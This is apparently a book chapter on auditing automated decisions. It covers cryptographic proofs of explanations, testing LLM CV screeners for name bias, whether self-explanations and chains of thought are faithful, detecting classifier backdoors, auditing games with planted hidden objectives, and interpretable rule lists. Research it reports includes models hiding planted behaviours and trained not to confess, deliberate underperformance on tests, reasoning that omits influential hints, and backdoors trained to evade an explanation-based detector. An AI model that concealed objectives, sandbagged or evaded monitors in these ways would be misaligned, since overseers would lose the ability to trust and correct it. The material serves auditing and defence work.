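None of these methods shows that the company used the same model for its decisions and its explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses two cryptographic techniques to prove this while keeping the model secret. The first is a commitment, a short string that the company publishes about its model. The string reveals nothing about the model's weights, but the company can't later claim that it belongs to different weights. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true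 without revealing anything else about the data.

ExpProof works like this for a bank and its customers:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It also publishes LIME's settings or commits to them.
2. A customer submits an application together with a random number. The bank adds a secret random number that it committed to earlier, and the sum determines LIME's altered copies. Neither side can therefore choose convenient copies.
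3. The bank returns the decision, the LIME explanation and a proof.
4. The customer's computer checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The proof covers the sampling, the model's outputs on the altered copies, the weight of each copy and the final linear fit. Repeating the whole fit inside the proof would be slow, so the bank instead proves that no other fit would be noticeably better. If the proof passes, there is only a negligible probability that the stated method would not have produced the explanation.

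Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on neural networks with two layers of 16 units each and on random forests with five or six trees, using income and credit data with 14 to 23 inputs. Proofs for the networks took up to 1.5 minutes to produce on a server with 64 processors and 0.12 seconds to check, and were at most 13 kilobytes long. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which the cryptographic software required, lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point.

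A small lender could manage these computing demands. One of the faster versions of LIME takes 1.17 minutes per proof, so a bank that refuses 1,000 people a day would need nearly 20 hours on one such server to prove each day's explanations. But the tests used only 300 altered copies per explanation, compared with 5,000 in the timing example by Ribeiro and colleagues, and many commercial models are far larger than those tested.

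If an applicant is far from the decision boundary, all of the altered copies near him may get the same decision, which leaves LIME with nothing to explain. Yadav and colleagues therefore also built a version that first finds a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains that case instead. This version took 4.85 minutes per proof.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) develops a broader framework for such proofs and concludes that full zero-knowledge auditing is best suited to audits on demand. A bank, for example, could produce proofs only for customers who contest a decision. It would still have to commit to the model before making those decisions, because otherwise it could choose a different model once it knew who had complained.

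### What a valid proof leaves open

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof cannot prevent a company from committing to a model that it trained to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations. The proof would pass, because the explanation would be LIME's output for that model. They suggest proofs of training, which show that the company produced the model by a stated training procedure. Someone would then have to judge whether the procedure and the data were acceptable.

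A valid proof also doesn't make an explanation more informative about other applicants, or make its settings appropriate. ExpProof could certify that the equal-weight surrogate for the two-input lender was calculated correctly, even though it gave the refused applicant a score of 35, which would have meant approval. The company could also try several settings in private before committing to one, unless an auditor or regulator had already fixed the settings.

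The same cryptography may be more useful for checking decisions than explanations. Cen and Alur left open how an auditor can know that she is querying the same model that customers use. If every answer came with a proof tied to one public commitment, she and the customers could check that their answers came from the same model. The proofs would also prevent the company from answering one of her queries with the model's output for a different input, as the simulated developer did in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues.

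She could then run her own tests for gender or compare approval rates, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, without seeing the weights. Researchers have also built zero-knowledge proofs that a secret model meets a stated fairness or accuracy requirement. For a requirement that depends on data, such as equal approval rates, the result is only as reliable as the sample of people used to test it, so the auditor should choose that sample after the company has committed to the model.

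## What changes when the audited system is a language model?

The tools described so far were built mainly for models that take a fixed set of inputs, such as income and debts, and return a score or a decision. A language model takes text and returns text. Employers increasingly use language models to screen CVs. An auditor can still query a CV screener, but most of what she knows about LIME and SHAP applies poorly to it.

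### Why the tabular tools fit poorly

A CV has no fixed list of inputs for LIME to vary. LIME can remove single words instead, but several words may reveal the same fact. An applicant's gender may show in her first name, a pronoun and her membership of a women's football club, so removing any one of them leaves the others.

Removing the name from a CV can still leave signs of the applicant's ethnicity and gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, turned 100 neutral CVs into 4,000 variants by adding languages, hobbies and volunteering that hinted at one of four ethnicities and one of two genders in Singapore. The language models they tested could infer both traits, and favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Languages alone were enough for the models to infer ethnicity.

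Deleting words also produces text that no applicant would write, such as "managed a team of for years". If the verdict changes, the auditor can't tell whether the missing fact or the broken sentence caused it. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) therefore edits whole concepts. A second language model rewrites the text so that, for example, two candidates swap genders and everything else stays the same. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to breast cancer records, and the edits produced medically inconsistent patients. An auditor who uses it should therefore read a sample of the edited texts.

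A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same CV may pass on one run and fail on the next. The auditor therefore has to run the original and edited versions repeatedly and estimate the difference between their pass rates. With 30 runs of each version and rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 percentage points. This many runs can detect an edit that reverses the verdict, but smaller effects take far more. She can often switch off most of the randomness, but then she may be testing a setting that the employer doesn't use.

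A language model can also write its own explanation, either when asked about its answer (a self-explanation) or by writing out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought). No separate method produces this explanation, so whoever trains the model also shapes what it writes about itself. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes two qualities: an explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. Language models are very good at writing plausible text, so the auditor has to test for faithfulness.

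### Testing a written explanation with queries

Suppose a screener rejects the CV of Jamal Jefferson, who has three years' experience, and gives "too little experience" as the reason. The auditor submits four versions of the CV 100 times each. The results here are invented:

| CV submitted | Invited to interview, out of 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 25 |
| Six years' experience instead of three | 80 |
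| Only the three years' experience, with nothing else about the applicant | 60 |
| Original with the name changed to Connor Koch | 65 |

In the second row, she tests **necessity** by changing what the explanation cites and checking whether the verdict changes. It does, so the stated reason, experience, did matter. In the third row, she tests **sufficiency** by keeping only what the explanation cites and checking whether the verdict stays the same. It doesn't, which suggests that something else in the CV also counted against him. Much of that was his name, which the explanation left out. Changing the name raises the invitation rate by 40 points, with a margin of error of about 13.

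The sufficiency test could not identify what was missing, so the auditor had to think of the name herself. Its result is also harder to interpret than the necessity test's, because a CV with only one line is unusual and the model may respond to that. But the necessity test can miss a factor that mattered. If the CV states the applicant's experience in two places and the auditor edits only one, the verdict may not change even though experience decided it.

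Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, write the two tests as formulas. Their system uses GPT-4o to label network messages as normal or critical and to quote the parts of the message that support the label. Let E be the quoted parts, x_E the message reduced to those parts, x₋E the message without them, f the label, s the model's stated confidence and ε a tolerance:

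- The explanation passes the sufficiency test if f(x_E) = f(x) and s(x_E) ≥ s(x) − ε.
- It passes the necessity test if f(x₋E) ≠ f(x) or s(x) − s(x₋E) ≥ ε.

The confidence is just a number the model writes, so Kong and colleagues give more weight to changed labels. Deletion suits their system better than it would suit a CV screener because each message is a short string of six coded fields.

To find out whether the name matters across applicants and not just for one CV, the auditor can run the name test on many CVs. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) draws names from the 100 most popular for each of four groups: Black men, Black women, white men and white women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) submitted 24,024 pairs of CVs to each model and reported the gap

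[P(yes | White) − P(yes | Black)] × 100.

If 5% of the pairs got different answers, a sample of that size would measure the gap to within about 0.3 percentage points. The test does not require an explanation from the model.

### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Another test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to altered inputs, a property researchers call **counterfactual simulatability**. A reader of the screener's explanation would correctly predict that more experience gets Jefferson an interview, but wrongly predict that a different name makes no difference.

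Mayne and colleagues measure this as

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it. If a reader's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

One study tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered topics such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. To avoid unnatural edits, the altered case for most topics came from the same dataset as the original and differed from it in at most two features. Five other language models acted as readers. The tested models' explanations helped these readers for all 18 models, with gains from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that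 self-explanations carry some information that an outsider can't get from the case and the answer.

For 5% to 15% of the explanations, however, all five readers predicted wrongly. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 could go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight on, and the explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved.

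The gain is an average, so explanations can score well while omitting a factor that decides few cases. In the income dataset, changing education made misleading explanations more common, but changing sex or race did not. This is mildly reassuring about concealed bias, but none of the tested models had been trained to conceal anything. The readers were also machines. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes human participants, who predict an answer before and after seeing the explanation.

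Simulatability matters most to people who can't query the model, such as rejected applicants.

### Do self-explanations name the true causes?

Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender.

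Their full method compares two numbers for each concept in a question. One is how much editing the concept changes the distribution of answers, and the other is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so it is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects. They applied it to 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 medical exam questions, with 50 responses to each version of a question:

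| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The table shows that the explanations are related to the true causes but miss a good deal. There were too few questions to establish which model is most faithful, since the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00.

The individual cases are more useful to an auditor than the scores. One question was which of two men helping at a bake sale, one rich and one low-income, was incompetent. GPT-3.5 got a seemingly good score of 0.72 on it, but the men's wealth had a large effect on its answers and only 2% of its explanations mentioned wealth. Both GPT models usually answered that the question was ambiguous instead of choosing a man. When the researchers removed the mention of wealth, both models frequently chose the man who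 had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered safety training, and the explanations left this out.

These models are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results fit earlier evidence from consistency checks. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) used such checks and concluded that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. An auditor therefore has to test the explanations of the particular screener the employer uses. She should also know whether the employer's prompt asks for explanations, because Tan and colleagues found that asking for them may amplify bias.

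### Does written reasoning do better?

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it might reflect what produced the answer more closely than an explanation written afterwards. Researchers usually test this with hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, and keep the cases where the model switches to that option. They then check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

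*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in their reasoning in 70% of those. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often. Models acknowledged a hint about a leaked answer key 79% of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer before only 36% of the time.

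These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher measures them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier score, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. Judging the same texts by a different method raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68% to 99%. An audit report that gives such a figure should include the hints and the judging instructions.

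Which text the auditor sees also matters. By a rough keyword count, about 88% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. There is little reason to mention anything but the answer in a short reply to a multiple-choice question, so Young's interpretation that models suppress the acknowledgment seems to go beyond the evidence. Still, an auditor who receives only the final answers clearly loses most of the information.

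Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. They argue that any readable account of a huge calculation must leave things out, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. To separate the two, they generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 responses for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or metadata, extra responses barely raised the chance.

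Omitting one reason doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false, as with Jefferson's experience. But in an audit of discrimination the omission is the problem, because an applicant receives only one explanation, even if one of the next 15 might have mentioned his name. An auditor, however, can request many explanations of the same verdict and look for reasons that appear only occasionally.

The auditor also cannot assume that this evidence will improve as models do, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

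### Can explanations reveal a hidden trigger?

An explanation that is unfaithful in a recognisable way can still be useful. Some companies use language models as classifiers that return a label and a short reason, for example to moderate comments. An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, so that any text containing a secret trigger gets the label they want.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, check whether the stated reason still matches the text. Their score, Groundedness Drift, is

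D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂).

G₁ is the share of the reason's content words that also occur in the text. G₂ is the similarity between the reason and the closest clause of the text, with more weight on distinctive words. Suppose a review says "wooden acting and a dull plot". If the model gives the reason "wooden acting, dull plot", D is 0. If a trigger forces the label "positive" and the model gives the reason "a delightful film", the reason shares no content words with the review and D is 1.

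The auditor needs 256 ordinary texts to set a threshold for each label that sends about 5% of ordinary texts to human review. She doesn't need to know the trigger or see inside the model. Liu and Zou tested two models with seven billion weights on five datasets and four kinds of attack. Without the check, at least 98.7% of the attacks succeeded. With it, fewer than 2% got through in 37 of the 40 combinations, and no more than 3.7% of ordinary texts went to review. In the worst exception, half of the attacks of one kind still got through on a Qwen model that sorted news articles. The same kind of attack almost always failed on the other model.

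These attackers had manipulated only the labels. When Liu and Zou also trained the Qwen news classifier to give reasons that matched the text, the score did about as well as guessing or worse. Between 69% and 92% of attacks got through, even with 10% of ordinary texts going to review.

Their second method adds sufficiency and necessity tests. The model quotes its evidence, then receives the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and separate pieces of the text. This lowered the share of successful attacks to between 46% and 63%, still far too high for automatic use. If the quoted evidence contains the trigger, the quote alone produces the attacker's label and removing it changes the label, so the explanation passes both tests. The tests also rely on the same compromised model that produced the explanation. Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates".

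The method also screens texts as they arrive and doesn't search for triggers. If an auditor tests a classifier before launch and never happens to submit the trigger, the method won't detect it.

### Searching for a behaviour nobody has named

In the tests above, the auditor mostly knows what she is looking for, such as an effect of names. She may also want to know whether a model has a harmful behaviour or objective that nobody has told her about. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier games with human auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four teams found the planted objective. In the other game, query access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

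AuditBench lets researchers repeat such games with a language model as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They trained each behaviour into the model using either example conversations or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

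The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most set-ups had one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Access | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model that writes many prompts | Queries | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper | Queries | 53.2% |
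| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | Queries | 51.6% |
| Altering the model's internal calculations to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the three query tools did no better than plain chat, because the auditor rarely used them well. Other white-box tools helped somewhat on the easiest models. For models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the auditor's success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, averaged over the five white-box tools. With the stronger training, the white-box tools made the auditor slightly worse on average. Sometimes the tools produced relevant evidence but the auditor still guessed wrong, and sometimes they produced false leads that wasted its time.

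This is evidence against assuming that internal access improves an audit by itself, but it doesn't show that such access is useless. Haiku is a small model, and a more capable auditor might make better use of the same tools. Narrow training of this kind also leaves traces that may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop naturally. The best query tools require the auditor to bypass the chat format or write part of the model's reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

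Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses to thousands of prompts for an unexpected one. It then tests possible causes by editing the prompt and collecting 30 responses to each version. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Each investigation takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs one or two dollars.

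Karvonen and colleagues tested whether internal tools would help one language model predict which edits change another's behaviour. They tried three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features, and none improved on reading the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The predictor was not allowed to change the prompt or the internals, because it could then have found the answer by experiment. An auditor can run such experiments, so editing the prompt is still the most direct way for her to find out what causes a particular answer.

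Open-ended searches are much less conclusive. Suppose half of all models had a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and the auditor could check every guess perfectly. If the auditor used the best tool, which had a success rate of 58%, a search that found nothing would still leave a 30% chance that the model had a hidden behaviour. For the hardest group of models, where the average success rate was 22%, the chance would be 44%.

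## Would an interpretable model be easier to audit, and what would it cost?

Auditors have to search language models for hidden behaviour because nobody can read the models. If a company's model consisted of four lines of rules, an auditor could check each line. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that companies should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

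### The argument against explaining

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who also co-wrote the reconstruction of COMPAS, argues that an explanation that matched a model on every input could replace the model. An explanation that can't replace it must therefore get some cases wrong. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, and the people who receive them can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

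Rudin concludes that explanations "must be wrong". This is convincing for global surrogates but too strong for local explanations, which can be correct without covering the whole model. For the lender with two yes-or-no inputs, the anchor "high debts, so refused" is true of everyone with high debts but doesn't describe anyone else. So an explanation that can't replace the model must be either wrong somewhere or incomplete.

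According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge may want to adjust the risk score for it, but judges who can't see the model may not know that the score leaves it out. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. COMPAS requires more than 130 answers, so if 1% of answers contain a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires will have at least one. The general score uses at most 28 inputs, so up to about 25% of those scores would be based on at least one error. For a model with three inputs, the figure would be about 3%.

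### Rule lists and small trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that apply in order. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, fitted rule lists to ProPublica's COMPAS records from Broward County. One of them predicts whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
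2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

An auditor can see immediately that the list uses sex. Among 19-year-olds with no prior offences, it predicts a new charge for men but not for women.

The software that produced the list, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of

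share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ = 0.005, a rule has to lower the error rate by at least half a percentage point to earn its place, which is about 31 of the 6,217 people in the training data. CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, and these can form nearly 25 billion ordered lists of five, too many to try one by one.

CORELS avoids checking most lists individually by discarding whole families of them at once. Suppose each rule adds a penalty of 0.005, and the best complete list so far has three rules and is wrong about 33% of people, for a total of 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. An unfinished list has two rules and has already misclassified 34% of people, for a total of 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35. Later rules can't correct these errors, because the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. CORELS can therefore discard every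 list that starts with those two rules. When no lists remain to check, it has proved that its best list is optimal.

This proof covers only the training data, the chosen λ and the conditions supplied. Still, an auditor can conclude from it that a poor result comes from those choices and not from an inadequate search.

The search takes longer as lists grow. On records of police stops in New York, Angelino and colleagues needed 0.6 seconds to prove that a two-rule list was optimal and about 27 minutes for lists of six to ten rules.

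A decision tree can branch in both directions at every step, so there are many more possible trees than rule lists of the same depth. Researchers can use the same formula to look for the best small tree, counting leaves (the tree's end points) instead of rules. The usual methods are greedy, meaning they choose the best split at each step and never revise it. Rudin notes that these methods may use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate.

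A greedy method can fail if, for example, people default when exactly one of two independent conditions holds, and each condition holds for half of them. Neither condition predicts default by itself, so splitting on either one does not improve a greedy method's predictions. A search over whole trees finds a four-leaf tree that is always right.

For the two-input lender, a tree with three leaves gives every score exactly: 30 for high debts, 40 for low debts and low income, and 60 for low debts and high income.

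### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine adds up one curve per input and, if needed, a small grid for each of a few pairs of inputs:

score = average + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

The training software cycles through the inputs many times, one input at a time. At each step it fits a very small tree that uses only that input and corrects a little of the remaining error. All the trees for income add up to a single curve, which the auditor can plot. The software treats the selected pairs of inputs in a similar way.

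If the lender used such a model, it would show separate contributions from income, debts and their combination in the refused applicant's case. SHAP merged these three contributions into two totals.

A scoring system is a simpler kind of additive model that uses whole-number points people can add up in their heads. Rudin gives an example that predicts arrest within three years of release. People aged 18 to 24 get one point, and people aged 40 or over lose one. A total of 0 points means a risk of 26.9%, and 1 point means 50%.

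Models with more inputs take more care to read. The boosting machines that Liu and Yang trained on stroke patients had 25 inputs and up to ten pairs, so an auditor might have to read as many as 35 plots. To check whether higher blood pressure ever lowers the predicted risk, she would have to combine the blood pressure curve with every pair that includes blood pressure. A program can do this exactly, without sampling any patients. But if two inputs are strongly correlated, training can divide their joint effect between their curves in several ways that predict almost equally well. The curves then show correctly what the model computes but are weak evidence of which input matters in the world.

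### How the rule list compared with COMPAS

Angelino and colleagues divided the records of 6,907 defendants into ten parts. For each part, they trained a rule list on the other nine and tested it on that part. On average, the lists were right about 66.5% of defendants, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The difference is well within the variation between the ten parts. Random forests, boosted trees and several other methods did no better.

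The comparison is imperfect because the researchers fitted the rule lists to Broward County's own records, while COMPAS was built elsewhere, and because they reduced COMPAS's ten-point score to a yes or no. Matching COMPAS is also a modest achievement, since always predicting "no" would have been right about 54% of the time. But the result undermines the claim that courts need a secret model with a long questionnaire to get this level of accuracy.

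The rule list doesn't even need sex. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences, CORELS found the same two rules in all ten rounds, and the accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS:

- If the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is under 25 and has two or three, predict yes.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In Liu and Yang's stroke experiment, all four kinds of model scored between 0.789 and 0.794 on the C statistic, the probability that a patient with the bad outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one without it. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that required entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin reports that an additive model won a prize and that interpretable models predicted as well as the black boxes.

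Readable models may also help developers improve their data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1% on the same data. Studying the models' results and then correcting the data improved the predictions much more.

### Why accurate simple models may exist

These results would be less surprising if most datasets allowed many good models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models in a class whose training error is close to the lowest possible:

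L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ,

where L is the error on the training data and θ is the extra error someone is willing to accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that meet this condition. The name comes from a Japanese film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently.

If the ratio is large, some of the good models are probably simple. Suppose 1% of all complex models are good enough, and the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. The chance that none of 459 simple models is good enough is 0.99^459, or just under 1%. If only 0.1% of complex models are good enough, it takes about 4,600 simple models to bring that chance down to about 1%.

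Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models aren't a random selection, and they also prove a version of the result without assuming random selection. This version requires that every complex model has a simple one close to it and that small changes to a model change its error only slightly. But a guarantee about new cases depends on the models' true error rates, which nobody can observe directly, so the theory can't establish in advance that a simple model will be accurate enough.

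*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, training several very different kinds of model and comparing their performance. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort. Different kinds of model do perform about equally well on both the Broward County records and the stroke data.

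Noise may explain why simple models perform as well as complex ones on so many datasets. Semenova, Chen and colleagues show in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that, because of how people usually train models, noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios, meaning that a larger share of the models in a given class are nearly as accurate as the best one. Whether someone reoffends or repays a loan depends on many things that no record contains, so a complex model has little more to learn from the records than a simple one.

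A large Rashomon set also has a drawback for an auditor, because its models can differ in whether they use protected inputs, as Rawal and colleagues point out. If the company's model is readable, the auditor can see whether it uses any and ask why.

### Newer competitors on tables

Rudin wrote that complex models often have no significant advantage on tabular data with meaningful inputs, but that claim needs testing against newer models. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the TabArena benchmark uses 51 datasets selected from 1,053. The models tested on it include explainable boosting machines and logistic regression, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026). But the 15 highest entries on a leaderboard in *TabArena* (2025) were all neural networks or boosted trees, and many combined several models.

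The leading models in 2026 were tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on many other tables. They use the training rows of a new table to predict a case without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's own report, gives an Elo rating of 1,910 for the top version and 1,866 for the standard version, compared with 1,631 for its predecessor from a few months earlier. On the usual Elo scale, the 235-point gap between the standard version and its predecessor means the standard version would win on about four datasets in five.

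Elo ratings show how often a model wins but not by how much. On average, the best model on each dataset had an error about 11% lower than the predecessor's, so an error of 0.200 would fall to 0.178. That reduction may be worth a lot of money to a large lender, but the difference is much smaller than one would expect from the ratings.

Results also vary widely between datasets. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports C statistics for 74 tables in one of its tests. On a breast cancer table, a foundation model scored 0.886, logistic regression 0.852, and three kinds of tree-based model between 0.773 and 0.830. On another medical table, logistic regression scored a perfect 1.000 and beat the foundation model.

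So it no longer seems safe to assume that an interpretable model will match the best black box on tabular data, though it often comes close. The company has to measure the loss in accuracy on its own data. Rudin proposes that companies introducing a black box be required to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A stronger version would forbid the black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. Under either version, a company could make a half-hearted attempt at the interpretable model, so an auditor should check which inputs and conditions it tried.

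Foundation models are also harder to audit because their predictions depend on the training rows that the company supplies as well as on the weights. An auditor who had the weights but not those rows couldn't reproduce any of the model's decisions.

Good interpretable models cost more to build, too. Rudin acknowledges that they require difficult computations and knowledge of the subject, and that many organisations lack analysts with the right training. She argues that when the stakes are high, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model.

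### Images and free text

The rule of thumb gives much less hope for images, since deep neural networks perform far better on them than simple models do. A rule about individual pixels would also mean nothing to a reader. Rudin describes a compromise, a network that compares parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures, called prototypes. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble its sparrow prototypes. The label depends on the weighted sum of these similarities, so the prototypes are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes the researchers had built them from.

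However, the network still calculates the similarities in other layers that nobody can interpret. An auditor can see that the network matched two throats, but not whether it compared their markings or the lighting. She would have to test this by altering the pictures.

Free text raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, and an auditor can't expect to read a large language model the way she would read a rule list.

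In some cases an employer could use a language model only to extract an applicant's years of experience and qualifications from a CV, then use a short list of rules to decide who gets an interview. The auditor could read the rules and test only the extraction, for example by changing the applicant's name and checking whether the extracted years stay the same. The employer would lose any useful information the language model had found elsewhere in the CV, and would have to measure that loss.

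### When readable models become too large

Models that researchers usually consider interpretable can still be hard to follow. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of such models and to predict how small changes to the input would affect them. People made more mistakes as the number of operations grew.

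A decision tree can be too large to read, which is a serious problem for an applicant or a judge but less so for an auditor with a computer. A program can check all 1,000 leaves of a tree and list those whose paths include a condition on gender. A single decision is also easier to follow than the whole tree, because only one path applies to each applicant. In a tree at most ten yes-or-no splits deep, that path has at most ten conditions.

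### Opaque inputs, trade secrets and gaming

A readable rule may contain an input that nobody can check. One of the rule lists for New York police stops predicts that a person has a weapon if the officer's reason for the stop was a "suspicious object". The rule is clear, but it depends on what each officer considers suspicious. Similarly, a lender's one-line rule might use a credit score from another company's secret model. The auditor then has to examine how that input was produced, which may be as hard as auditing a black box.

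Companies also object that disclosure would give away their trade secrets. Rudin accepts that a company charging for each prediction could lose its profits if everyone could copy its model. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they release publicly, which might attract universities and charities more than commercial vendors. But auditing doesn't require publication. The company could let an auditor read the model in a secure room, as Casper and colleagues propose for white-box access. A very simple model is also hard to keep secret, since a single closest counterfactual can reveal a linear classifier's whole rule.

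It is harder to dismiss the objection that people who know a model's rules may game it, changing their behaviour just to get a better result. Rudin replies that this reveals a badly designed model, because improving one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. The reply works for inputs such as unpaid debts, since paying them off makes default less likely. It works less well for fraud detection, where a fraudster may easily avoid a useful warning sign without becoming honest. Age and past convictions are almost impossible for a defendant to game. With the rule about suspicious objects, the officer is best placed to game the model, and could record that reason to justify a search.

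### Do people catch a clear model's mistakes?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing a model's internals helps people use it. In four experiments, about 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight inputs, but the two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments.

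People who saw the clear model with two inputs were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow good predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. In the first two experiments, participants did worse with a model's help than they would have by accepting its predictions, though better than people who had no model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. In three of the four experiments, **people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't**. The exception was the experiment where participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model. In the last experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a message warned participants about the unusual combination of rooms.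 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment.

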